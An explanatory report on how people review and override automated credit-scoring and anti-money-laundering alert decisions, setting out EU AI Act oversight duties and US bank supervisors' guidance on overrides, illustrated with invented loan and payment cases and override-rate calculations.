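# Human review and override of automated credit and compliance decisions under EU and US rules

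## How automated credit and compliance decisions are made, and where a person can step in

Lenders use software to decide who gets a loan, and banks use it to flag payments that may involve money laundering, fraud or someone under sanctions. A reviewer is an employee who examines a case and either confirms the scoring or screening system's result or overrides it, replacing it with their own decision. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of some of these systems. American bank supervisors address many of the same issues through guidance on how banks should manage their models. Two invented cases, a loan and a payment, show where a person can step in.

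### A loan application

A woman applies online for an unsecured loan of 10,000. She enters her income, her job and how long she has lived at her address. The bank adds her credit report, which it buys from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people borrow and repay. A scoring model then turns all this into one number. In the simplest models, each answer earns points and the score is their sum.

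*Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examiners' manual with text dating back to 2007, plainly describes what happens next. Most scores only rank borrowers, with a higher score meaning a safer borrower. To learn how safe, the bank has to check how well its own past borrowers at each score repaid their loans. It then picks a cut-off, the score at which the system switches from declining to approving. Managers weigh the revenue from extra approvals against the extra loans that will go bad, so a competitor with the same scores may choose a different cut-off. Some banks also set a band of scores in which a person reviews the application further. Suppose this bank has a cut-off of 640 and a review band from 620 to 659, and the applicant scores 628.

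Her application now passes through rules on loan size, income and pricing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes four possible results in *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026): automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. Most unsecured loans are approved or declined automatically, while recommendations generally go to a member of staff. Secured loans usually get some manual attention anyway, because someone has to consider what the collateral is worth.

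The applicant's result is a recommended decline, and the bank sends her file to a reviewer. Sending a case to a person before any decision takes effect is called a referral. The reviewer finds three missed payments from two years ago, a hospital letter covering the same months, and a clean record since. The reviewer approves the loan. This is a low-side override, the approval of an applicant whose score falls below the cut-off. A high-side override is the decline of an applicant whose score meets the cut-off. It would have been a high-side override if she had scored 700 and the reviewer had declined her after learning that she lost her job last week. If the reviewer had agreed with the recommended decline, there would have been a referral but no override.

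Lenders do not all define overrides the same way. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), an article from a compliance vendor, also counts changes to the interest rate or other terms that the algorithm set. The economist Stanley Longhofer objected to the word "override" in the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of views from lenders, academics and a consumer advocate. He argued that a mortgage scoring model sorts applications into yes, no and maybe, and that the maybes were always going to need human judgment, so a person who decides one of them is not overriding anything. The definition matters in practice because two banks with identical lending habits can report very different override rates if only one of them counts approvals inside its review band.

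### A payment alert

A bank's monitoring system uses alerts to flag customers or payments that may involve crime or sanctions. Suppose a small bakery usually receives a few hundred a day in card payments. One morning it receives 18,000 from a company abroad, and by the afternoon the owner has sent most of it on to a third country. This triggers an alert because the system has a rule for money that comes in and leaves within a day.

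At this bank, a second model scores each alert. The system automatically closes alerts that score below 30 and escalates the rest to an analyst for review. The bakery's alert scores 55. The analyst reads the customer's file, compares earlier payments and asks the owner for paperwork. Two invoices show that the bakery sold an old oven to a buyer abroad and ordered a new one from a foreign manufacturer, so the analyst closes the alert and records why. Without a believable explanation, the case would go to an investigator and the bank would report its suspicion to the authorities. In the United States, it would do this by filing a suspicious activity report. Sanctions screening is similar, but the system compares names before the money moves, and the bank holds the payment until someone has cleared the match.

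Closing the bakery's alert was not an override, because the system had only flagged it for human review. Suppose instead that the alert had scored 22 and the system had closed it. If an analyst checking a sample of closed alerts then recognises the foreign buyer from an earlier fraud case, reopens the file and escalates it, that is an override, because it replaces the system's result. Nobody outside the bank is likely to complain about an alert that the system wrongly closed, whereas a declined credit applicant knows about the decline and may complain.

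### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases for the human role turn up throughout this field, and people use them loosely. Human-in-the-loop means that a person must approve the output before anyone uses it. Human-on-the-loop means that the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The OCC uses both terms in the framework on AI that OCC (2026) issued to its examiners in November. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the on-the-loop person needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.)

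Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a test that settles most doubtful cases. A person is in the loop if no decision would be made without them, and on the loop if the decision would be made anyway. By this test, a system that acts once a human approves differs in kind from one that acts unless a human vetoes within, say, ten minutes, though the two may look almost alike on a screen. A compulsory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become, so the test does not show whether the person's involvement does any good. A reviewer with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, can end up approving every decision.

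A bank will usually have both arrangements. The applicant with 628 points had a person in the loop, because her loan could not go ahead without the reviewer. An applicant with 720 is approved automatically, with a person on the loop who can only watch the stream of approvals and halt it if something looks wrong. In compliance, a payment held for a possible sanctions match has a person in the loop, while the automatic closing of low-scoring alerts has a person on the loop. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) names fraud detection as a natural fit for on-the-loop oversight, because periodic intervention does not slow the work down.

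Baum and Laux distinguish a person who can act before a particular output takes effect from one who reads the logs afterwards and can only improve later decisions. Someone who checks a bank's daily batch of approvals before the bank releases them is the first kind, however long the batch has waited. The distinction is slightly less clear in banking, since a bank can reopen a closed alert but can hardly take back a loan it has paid out.

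### Case review, system monitoring and model validation

The reviewers described so far look at single files. Banks also do two other kinds of checking that people often confuse with reviewing single files, and a bank can be good at one of the three and bad at the others.

Case review determines what should happen to one applicant or one alert. System monitoring tracks patterns across many cases, such as how many applications reviewers approve below the cut-off, how those loans perform, and whether automatic closures jumped after a software update. It covers the staff and the data feeds as well as the model. Model validation tests the model itself. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the three federal bank supervisors issued together in April 2026, validation includes assessing the model's design and assumptions and comparing its outputs with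 what later happened. The same chapter covers ongoing monitoring of a model's performance, so system monitoring and model validation overlap in American usage.

An example from the FDIC manual shows why careful case review cannot replace other checks. Based on a credit bureau's chart, a bank expects one in every twenty accounts at a certain score to go bad, but five do. A reviewer could read any of those twenty files and find nothing odd. The problem appears only when someone counts the bad accounts, and the bank fixes it by recalibrating, which means correcting the default rate it attaches to that score. Case review also misses people to whom the model wrongly gives high scores, because they are approved automatically and no reviewer opens their files.

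A model can pass every statistical test and still be wrong about an individual applicant, because validation measures how the model performs across a population. Validation is also slow, since the bank has to wait until enough loans have been repaid or gone bad. In the meantime, the FDIC recommends benchmarking, which means comparing the model's scores with those from another method or data source.

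### Why firms allow overrides, and why they limit them

The main reason to allow overrides is that a score can use only a limited set of facts. Michael LaCour-Little, then at Wells Fargo Home Mortgage, wrote in the San Francisco Fed collection that overrides are most frequent when the score leaves out an important risk factor, and that a high override rate may mean the model needs rebuilding. Kevin Stein, of a California coalition for fair access to credit, said that scores tended to miss years of punctual rent and utility payments.

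Errors in the data are another reason for human review. The FDIC notes that some lenders do not report a card's credit limit to the bureaus, and the scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance in place of the limit. A customer with a limit of 5,000 whose highest balance was 1,000 and who now owes 900 is using 18 percent of the available credit, but the model calculates 90 percent and lowers the score. A reviewer who has the card statement can quickly correct the error.

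Models can also miss unusual circumstances. The illness in the loan case is based on Longhofer's example of an applicant whose past delinquencies trace back to a documented medical problem from which the applicant has recovered. Such events are too rare, or too much a matter of interpretation, for a model to learn from. Longhofer added that research had found these irregularities more often in applications from lower-income and minority households, so a lender that never overrides may shut out creditworthy people in those groups especially. Models have used more data since 2003 and so miss fewer facts, but they still learn little from events that rarely occur in their data.

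The first argument for limits is that discretion can lead to unequal treatment. Stein retold a story from 1996, when Lawrence Lindsey, a Federal Reserve governor, was refused a toy shop's credit card, apparently because too many lenders had looked up his credit record. The trade press predicted that lenders would look harder at scores to keep this from happening to creditworthy people. Stein wondered whether the refusal of a poor or immigrant applicant would have prompted any such reconsideration. Discretion can also allow discrimination. Dan Immergluck, another contributor, cited the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender had favoured non-minority applicants when it overrode scores. Reviewers who mean no harm will still treat similar files differently if they have no common rules.

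Overrides also make the model less useful. The FDIC says that a high volume of them amounts to having no cut-off at all. In a hypothetical example, a bank approves 10,000 applicants above its cut-off and expects 2 percent, or 200, to default. Reviewers also approve 1,000 applicants below the cut-off (low-side overrides), from a score range where 8 percent default. If the reviewers choose no better than chance, these approvals add 80 defaults and raise the overall rate to about 2.5 percent. If they can identify 1,000 applicants who are as safe as those above the cut-off, the rate stays at 2 percent and the bank gains good customers. The benefit of overrides therefore depends on whether reviewers know something relevant that the model does not capture. Overrides make that harder to determine, because the people approved below the cut-off are no longer typical of their score, and the bank cannot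 observe whether the people declined above it would have repaid.

The number of overrides is hard to interpret on its own. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) listed excessive overrides among the bad practices that examiners had found. In its current handbook, the OCC says that a large number of exceptions to lending policy, a broader category than overrides, may mean that the bank is taking on too much risk or that its policy is too strict, while having none can mean that the policy is too loose or too vague to break. Longhofer also worried about too few overrides, because a second look takes effort and investors may not want to buy a mortgage that the model first rejected.

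### The supervisors, and the difference between law and guidance

In the EU, each member state appoints authorities to enforce the AI Act. For banks, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, writes guidelines that national banking supervisors apply. Data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives customers rights against purely automated decisions.

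In the United States, which federal agency supervises a bank depends largely on the bank's charter. The OCC supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises the other state-chartered banks it insures. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces rules under consumer credit law. State regulators also charter banks and license many nonbank lenders.

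The documents these bodies publish differ in legal force. The AI Act, the GDPR and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act are binding law, and a firm that breaks them can face penalties or orders to change what it does. Guidance describes what a supervisor regards as good practice. The Federal Reserve and its sister agencies state that their 2026 model guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. European guidelines fall somewhere between binding law and guidance, because a national supervisor must declare whether it complies with them and give reasons if it does not.

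According to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the previous model guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although it was labeled guidance. That finding concerned what agencies must submit to Congress and did not make the guidance enforceable against a bank. But banks pay attention to what examiners ask. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now bring up AI in every routine examination, including its use in lending and sanctions screening, but have not so far required particular practices.

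## What the EU AI Act requires for credit scoring

Apart from banning some AI systems outright, the AI Act places its heaviest duties on those it classifies as high-risk. Point 5(b) of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI systems meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establish their credit score, but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A model like the one that gave the loan applicant 628 points is therefore high-risk if it qualifies as an AI system, while the system that flagged the bakery's payment normally is not. The Bank of Finland counts only one other financial use in Annex III, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the start of lenders' duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

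### Which lending systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, give the most detailed reading of point 5(b). In the Commission's view, creditworthiness means a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe, and a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A system that evaluates creditworthiness or produces a credit score is high-risk. This includes a credit bureau's scoring system, even though lenders make the decisions. A system that only sets interest rates is not high-risk under this point, even if it uses a credit score, but one that assesses the borrower and sets the rate in a single process is.

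A bank cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having reviewers make the final decisions. The Commission looks at the system's intended purpose, which stays the same whether or not a person approves the result. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so adding it does not make a system low-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list, such as those that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not any system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's economic situation, so a credit-scoring model will rarely qualify for the exemption. A tool that copies income figures from payslips into a form is more likely to qualify. But the Commission treats connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision, so a bank cannot split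 its scoring system into modules and exempt each one. A provider that uses the exemption must still register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, lawmakers in 2026 rejected a proposal to drop that requirement.

The Commission also narrows point 5(b) by type of loan. It counts ordinary loans, mortgages, credit lines and card limits as essential services, but not premium credit cards, loans for leisure or travel, or borrowing to trade securities. The provider has to show that its system is only for the excluded products. A single model for all of a lender's personal loans is still high-risk, because it scores applications for new boilers as well as holidays.

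Lending to companies falls outside point 5(b), so a model that uses balance sheets to score a company is not high-risk. The Commission's draft is harder to follow on small firms. It treats sole traders as natural persons even when they act in the course of business, but one of its examples, a model that scores the owner of a business with no separate legal identity, falls outside point 5(b) as long as the model uses only business data. For a self-employed plumber with one bank account, it may be impossible to separate business data from personal data. The draft also excludes the assessment of an owner who backs a loan to their company, because the company is the main beneficiary, even though the lender is plainly examining a person's finances. A lender that scores sole traders with its consumer model should expect the high-risk rules to apply.

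The fraud exception applies when a system's main purpose is to detect fraud, as with a tool that spots forged payslips or altered identity cards. The tool stays outside point 5(b) even if its output later feeds into the credit assessment. As a result, Article 14 does not cover the tool even when it wrongly flags an applicant's payslip as forged and the bank rejects her application because of it.

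Most anti-money-laundering tools fall outside point 5(b) because they do not assess creditworthiness. A customer-risk model that a bank built both to raise money-laundering alerts and to set credit scores would fall within it. The fraud exception does not cover anti-money-laundering tools, because the Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud. The main rules on human review of alerts are in other legislation, including the EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation.

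Several systems used before or after the credit decision are also excluded. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists chatbots that help customers fill in an application, tools that value collateral, tools that manage complaints, and systems that monitor existing loans for the bank's internal risk purposes. Monitoring systems are excluded only if that monitoring is their sole purpose. A bank that used the same model to decide whether to raise a customer's card limit would probably lose the exclusion, since the Commission counts higher card limits among the essential services.

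### Whether a simple scorecard is an AI system

These requirements apply only to AI systems. The original Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A neural network trained on past loans clearly meets this definition. A scorecard whose points credit officers chose entirely from experience does not, because it does not infer how to generate its outputs, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

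Many scorecards lie between these cases because they only add up points when in use, but the points were derived from data. Analysts often build them with logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights on income, payment history and other facts that best fit which past borrowers defaulted. They then turn the weights into points.

Lenders can cite the Commission's separate February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system to argue that logistic scorecards fall outside it. One passage excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, and gives linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. The Commission reasons that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats many years of established use as a sign of this, and lenders have used logistic scorecards for decades.

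The opposite reading, that a credit scorecard is an AI system, is also reasonable. The passage is about making optimisation more efficient, and the Commission's examples include faster physics simulations, which have little in common with predicting whether a person will repay. The same guidelines list supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled past cases, among the techniques that make something an AI system. Fitting a scorecard to repaid and defaulted loans matches that description. The May 2026 draft includes a system that turns payment behaviour and income into a number as an example of a high-risk system, and it makes no exception for simple methods.

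Neither set of guidelines is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. A lender that treats its logistic scorecard as exempt is relying on one disputed passage. It would also have to check the scorecard's inputs, because a simple scorecard that uses an income estimate from a machine-learning model is probably part of a larger AI system.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

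The July 2026 amendment did not change Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text. Most of the article concerns how the provider designs the system. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

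**Paragraph 1** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including through suitable interface tools. A design that shows the reviewer only the word "decline" and a number may fall short, however good the reviewer is. The Act does not define "effectively" or set a measure for it, such as a minimum share of errors that reviewers should catch.

**Paragraph 2** aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the bank uses the system as intended and under misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, such as applying a score built for small loans to mortgages. The bank's own credit losses are not among these risks. In lending, the Commission's main concerns are discrimination and loss of access to essential services. A bank whose reviewers look only for risky approvals protects itself from losses but still has to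 deal with applicants the system wrongly declines.

**Paragraph 3** requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A system may need one or both of two kinds of measures. The provider builds the first kind into the system where technically feasible. For example, the software could hold every recommended decline until a reviewer records a decision. The deployer carries out the second kind, such as sending every applicant with a very short credit history to a reviewer. The provider must identify both kinds before the system goes on the market or into service. A bank that buys a model should therefore read the oversight instructions before it signs the contract, because it will have to staff the measures they require.

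Under Article 25, a bank also becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of an existing system so that the system becomes high-risk, for instance by turning a general AI assistant into a tool that scores borrowers. The amendment requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

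**Paragraph 4** lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. A reviewer might need to know that the model learned from very few recent immigrants.
- Stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 628 reflects how often similar past borrowers defaulted and does not prove that this applicant will.
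- Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or stop it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a lender, this could mean that new applications wait for staff instead of being declined.

The provider has to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a small lender's tool may need less than a system that scores millions of people. A provider could also meet paragraph 4 in full and sell the system to a bank whose reviewers never override anything.

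These four paragraphs do not require a person to approve each loan. As far as Article 14 is concerned, the bank may approve the applicant with 720 points and decline one with 500 automatically, provided that a person is on the loop, meaning that someone can step in and reverse the result.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 supports this reading. It prohibits a deployer from acting on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. There are exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Lawmakers thus made human approval compulsory for one kind of system and did not extend the requirement to credit. The rule also does not cover a bank's check that an applicant's face matches her passport, because Annex III excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

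Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system "in any particular situation", which is a demanding standard for a highly automated lender. If a bank declines 3,000 applications a night and its staff cannot reopen any of them, the overseer cannot override an individual result, even with a stop button. The bank needs a way for doubtful cases to reach a person in time, whether through a review band, a sample of declines or a customer's complaint. Article 22 of the GDPR separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank that complies with Article 14 may still need to involve a person.

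### What Article 26 adds for the bank

Article 14 covers what the system makes possible, while Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). A bank can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a well-trained analyst may lack authority if a manager must sign off on every override, and a senior credit officer who must clear 200 files in a day has authority but lacks support. The Act sets no minimum training hours or maximum caseload, and it lets the bank decide how to organise its staff to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

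Article 4 already imposes a lighter duty. Since February 2025, it has required providers and deployers to address AI literacy among their staff. Under the 2026 amendment, they must only take measures to support the development of that literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Training that satisfies Article 4 may therefore fall short of Article 26, which requires overseers to have the necessary competence.

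Article 26 also requires the bank to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. Where the bank controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to assess them, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend the system.

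Banks get two concessions here because financial law already regulates their internal governance. A bank that complies with those rules automatically meets the duty to monitor the system, and it can keep the logs as part of the records that financial law requires. Credit bureaus not regulated under EU financial services law get neither concession, as the Bank of Finland points out.

Neither concession covers human oversight. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority reported on a mapping exercise that compared the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring with EU banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions, but also no derogation for human oversight. A bank can reuse its credit committees, delegated lending limits and training records as evidence, but it still has to show that these arrangements meet Articles 14 and 26. For example, a committee that approves the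 credit policy once a year does not enable anyone to override an individual result.

### The impact assessment, the right to an explanation and the fines

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Most private companies are exempt, but the article covers deployers of credit-scoring systems. A bank that uses such a system must describe the process in which it will use it, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how it will carry out human oversight and what it will do if those harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

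The bank then reports the results to the authority that supervises it under the AI Act, which can later compare the written description of oversight with what reviewers do. The 2026 amendment cuts some paperwork by letting the bank refer to its data protection impact assessment. It also requires the AI Office, a body within the Commission, to prepare a questionnaire template.

Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the applicant could still ask for an explanation if the reviewer had relied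 on her score of 628 and declined her. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it does not entitle the person to a new decision.

Article 99 caps fines at 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's main duties, including compliance with Article 14, or of a deployer's duties under Article 26. A bank with a turnover of 2 billion euros could therefore face a fine of up to 60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extends this to "small mid-caps". The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as firms with fewer than 750 employees that also stay below certain financial limits. A lender in this group with a turnover of 100 million euros would face a fine of at most 3 million rather than 15 million.

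The list of breaches subject to these maximums does not include Articles 27 and 86. Member states must set the penalties for breaches not on the list, so the penalty for skipping an impact assessment may differ from country to country.

### When the duties start, and which existing models escape them

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the classification rules and Articles 14, 26 and 27.

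Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The more natural reading is that applicants cannot use the right before then, but the amending regulation does not address this.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to the providers and deployers of a high-risk system introduced before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A scoring model that a bank puts into service in 2026 and does not significantly redesign could stay outside these rules indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, which could affect a state lender that counts as a public authority.

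The exemption applies to a system's type and model, not to each copy. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that lawfully placed one unit on the market before the deadline can keep supplying more units of the same type and model as long as the design doesn't change. A bank could therefore buy a vendor's 2026 scoring model in 2029 and have no duties under Articles 14 and 26 for it.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. The preamble to the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that term partly by whether the provider planned for the change in its first conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the high-risk requirements. An older scoring model never had this assessment, so that part of the definition cannot be applied to it. Retraining the model on new data with new variables probably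 changes its design, while a small correction to the default rate attached to each score probably does not. Many routine updates fall between these two cases, and a bank that wants to keep the exemption has an incentive to delay improvements that might benefit applicants.

### The unfinished guidelines and standards

The European Commission was due to publish its guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 but did not publish the draft until 19 May. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 June as the end of the consultation, while the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave 23 July, with a final version expected by the end of the year. There was no sign of a final version in early December, so the exclusions for travel loans and company owners could still change.

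The draft covers only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission must also write guidelines on how to apply the requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, but the amendment sets no date for those guidelines. The Act doesn't specify how much time a reviewer needs or what an overseer should do about thousands of automatic declines, but the guidelines could.

Technical standards are meant to supply much of the missing detail. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are preparing the standards for the AI Act. Their draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency.

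Late standards were a main reason for the postponement, and the amendment's preamble cites them along with delays in setting up national authorities. Cooley explains that the extra 16 months should give the standards bodies time to finish. A finished oversight standard would mostly help providers design and document their systems. A bank would still have to prove that its own reviewers have enough time and authority. The duties will apply on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standard is ready.

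## What US bank supervisors expect

US bank supervisors have dealt with human overrides through guidance rather than a rule like Article 14. From 1997 until April 2026, they told banks to track overrides and check how the resulting loans performed. They then withdrew that guidance and wrote nothing about overrides to replace it. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers human oversight of AI, but said the framework set no expectations for banks.

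### The 1997 bulletin on credit scoring

The OCC's 1997 bulletin, *Credit Scoring Models*, covered overrides in more detail than either of the model guidance documents that followed it. In the appendix, the OCC sorted overrides by reason. In a policy override, staff follow management's special rule for a certain kind of application. An informational override relies on facts that are not in the model, such as large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override rests on "gut feeling". The reviewer who approved the applicant with 628 points made an informational override, because the hospital letter was not among the model's inputs.

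The OCC expected managers to know how many overrides of each type their staff made and how well those loans performed. A single total can hide large differences between types. If loans approved on documented facts perform well and loans approved on instinct perform badly, the bank can stop overrides based on instinct and keep those based on documented facts.

The bulletin also gave formulas for override rates, because lenders and vendors were calculating them differently. The high-side rate is the number of declined applicants above the cut-off, divided by all applicants above it. The low-side rate is the number of approved applicants below the cut-off, divided by all applicants below it.

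Review bands complicate this. Some banks left everyone in the band out of the calculation, on the grounds that the system had not decided those cases. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band as the cut-off. Suppose the bank with the review band from 620 to 659 receives 3,400 applications:

| Score | Applicants | Approved | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
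| 620 to 659 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 660 and above | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 |

The high-side rate is 100 out of 2,000, or 5 percent. If the bank ignores the band, its low-side rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3 percent. By the OCC's method, the low-side rate is 230 out of 1,400, or about 16 percent. That method counts an approved applicant with 650 points as a low-side override, although the bank's own cut-off is 640. It can make a bank look undisciplined when its reviewers are only deciding the cases that fall in the band, as they are supposed to. But it includes the marginal cases, where reviewers have the most influence and which the OCC particularly wanted banks to evaluate.

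The OCC told banks to set their own maximum override rate in policy rather than setting one for them, and noted that vendors usually suggested a reasonable level in their manuals. Whether a rate is excessive depends on the product, whether the score determines the decision or only informs it, and how far the bank has moved from human judgment to automation. A temporary rise was acceptable while staff learned to trust a new system. Banks were to phase out overrides they could not show to be effective.

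BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, told a reader that OCC examiners were rumoured to look for possible discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10 percent of scores. It added that the figure was not in the written examination procedures and could change at any time. Such a limit means little without a definition of the override rate. The bank in the table has a low-side rate of 3 percent or 16 percent, depending on how it treats the band, and a rate of just under 10 percent if it divides all 330 overrides by all 3,400 applications.

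In 1997 the OCC mainly treated a high override rate as a sign of poor discipline. If a model properly reflected the risks a bank was willing to take, frequent overrides defeated the purpose of using it. But the OCC also wanted banks to watch the rate for signs that the model was missing something important about borrowers.

Under the bulletin, a bank that based its decisions on both a score and a person's judgment was also supposed to confirm regularly that each was valid. This takes time because, as the OCC noted, the creditworthiness of newly approved borrowers can take 18 to 24 months to become clear. The OCC recommended logging events, such as changes in lending strategy, so that analysts could later work out why results had shifted. It also told banks to set clear rules on who could override a score and when.

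### The 2011 guidance and what overrides show about a model

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, covered all the models a bank relied on. The OCC issued the same text to the banks it supervises (OCC 2011). The guidance addressed overrides as part of ongoing monitoring, which was part of model validation.

US bank supervisors recognised that users of almost any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output. They saw these overrides as a sign that the model had limitations or was not working as intended. They expected banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and to track and analyse how the overridden cases turned out. If the override rate was high, or if overrides consistently improved on the model's results, the model often needed revision or redevelopment.

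The 2011 guidance has a different emphasis from the 1997 bulletin. Suppose reviewers approve 300 applicants below the cut-off because the applicants have paid their rent on time for years. The model predicts that 8 percent will default, but only 2 percent do. By the bulletin's standards, these overrides are effective and can continue. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank should also ask why the model has no data on rent. If the bank adds the data, many of these applicants will score above the cut-off and no longer need a reviewer.

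If the same 300 borrowers had defaulted at 8 percent, as the model predicted, rebuilding the model to match the reviewers' choices would make it worse. A bank therefore needs to know both the reasons for its overrides and their results, and the agencies asked for both.

The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which the FDIC adopted in 2017, also introduced effective challenge, the critical analysis of a model by people who can get it changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence. The agencies suggested judging influence partly by results, such as a record of models the bank changed because of validation work.

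The agencies were wary of relying on a model's users to criticise it, because users tend to challenge only the results that hurt them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume, for example, will readily question a decline but has little reason to question an approval. If such officers make the overrides, the bank's records will contain plenty of evidence about applicants the model underrates but very little about those it overrates. The agencies therefore advised banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well.

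The Federal Reserve addressed the guidance to every banking organisation it supervised, with allowances for size and complexity. The FDIC did not expect it to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or especially risky. Banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), contains the new text. The OCC's Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the 1997 credit-scoring bulletin and its appendix, the OCC's model risk handbook, and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models.

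The new guidance has no passage on overrides, and so no advice on counting them, recording the reasons for them or interpreting a high override rate. The nearest term is "overlay", an adjustment to a model's output, such as raising every predicted default rate by a fifth when unemployment climbs. Unlike an override, which changes the result for one borrower, an overlay usually changes the results for a whole group. The agencies did not explain the omission in either the letter or the OCC's bulletin.

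The agencies kept the idea of effective challenge, which now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. They dropped the advice to encourage good criticism through pay, but they still mention conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. Effective challenge applies to the model rather than to individual cases. A reviewer who overrides 50 declines helps those 50 applicants, but the model stays the same until someone with influence studies the reasons for the overrides and acts on them.

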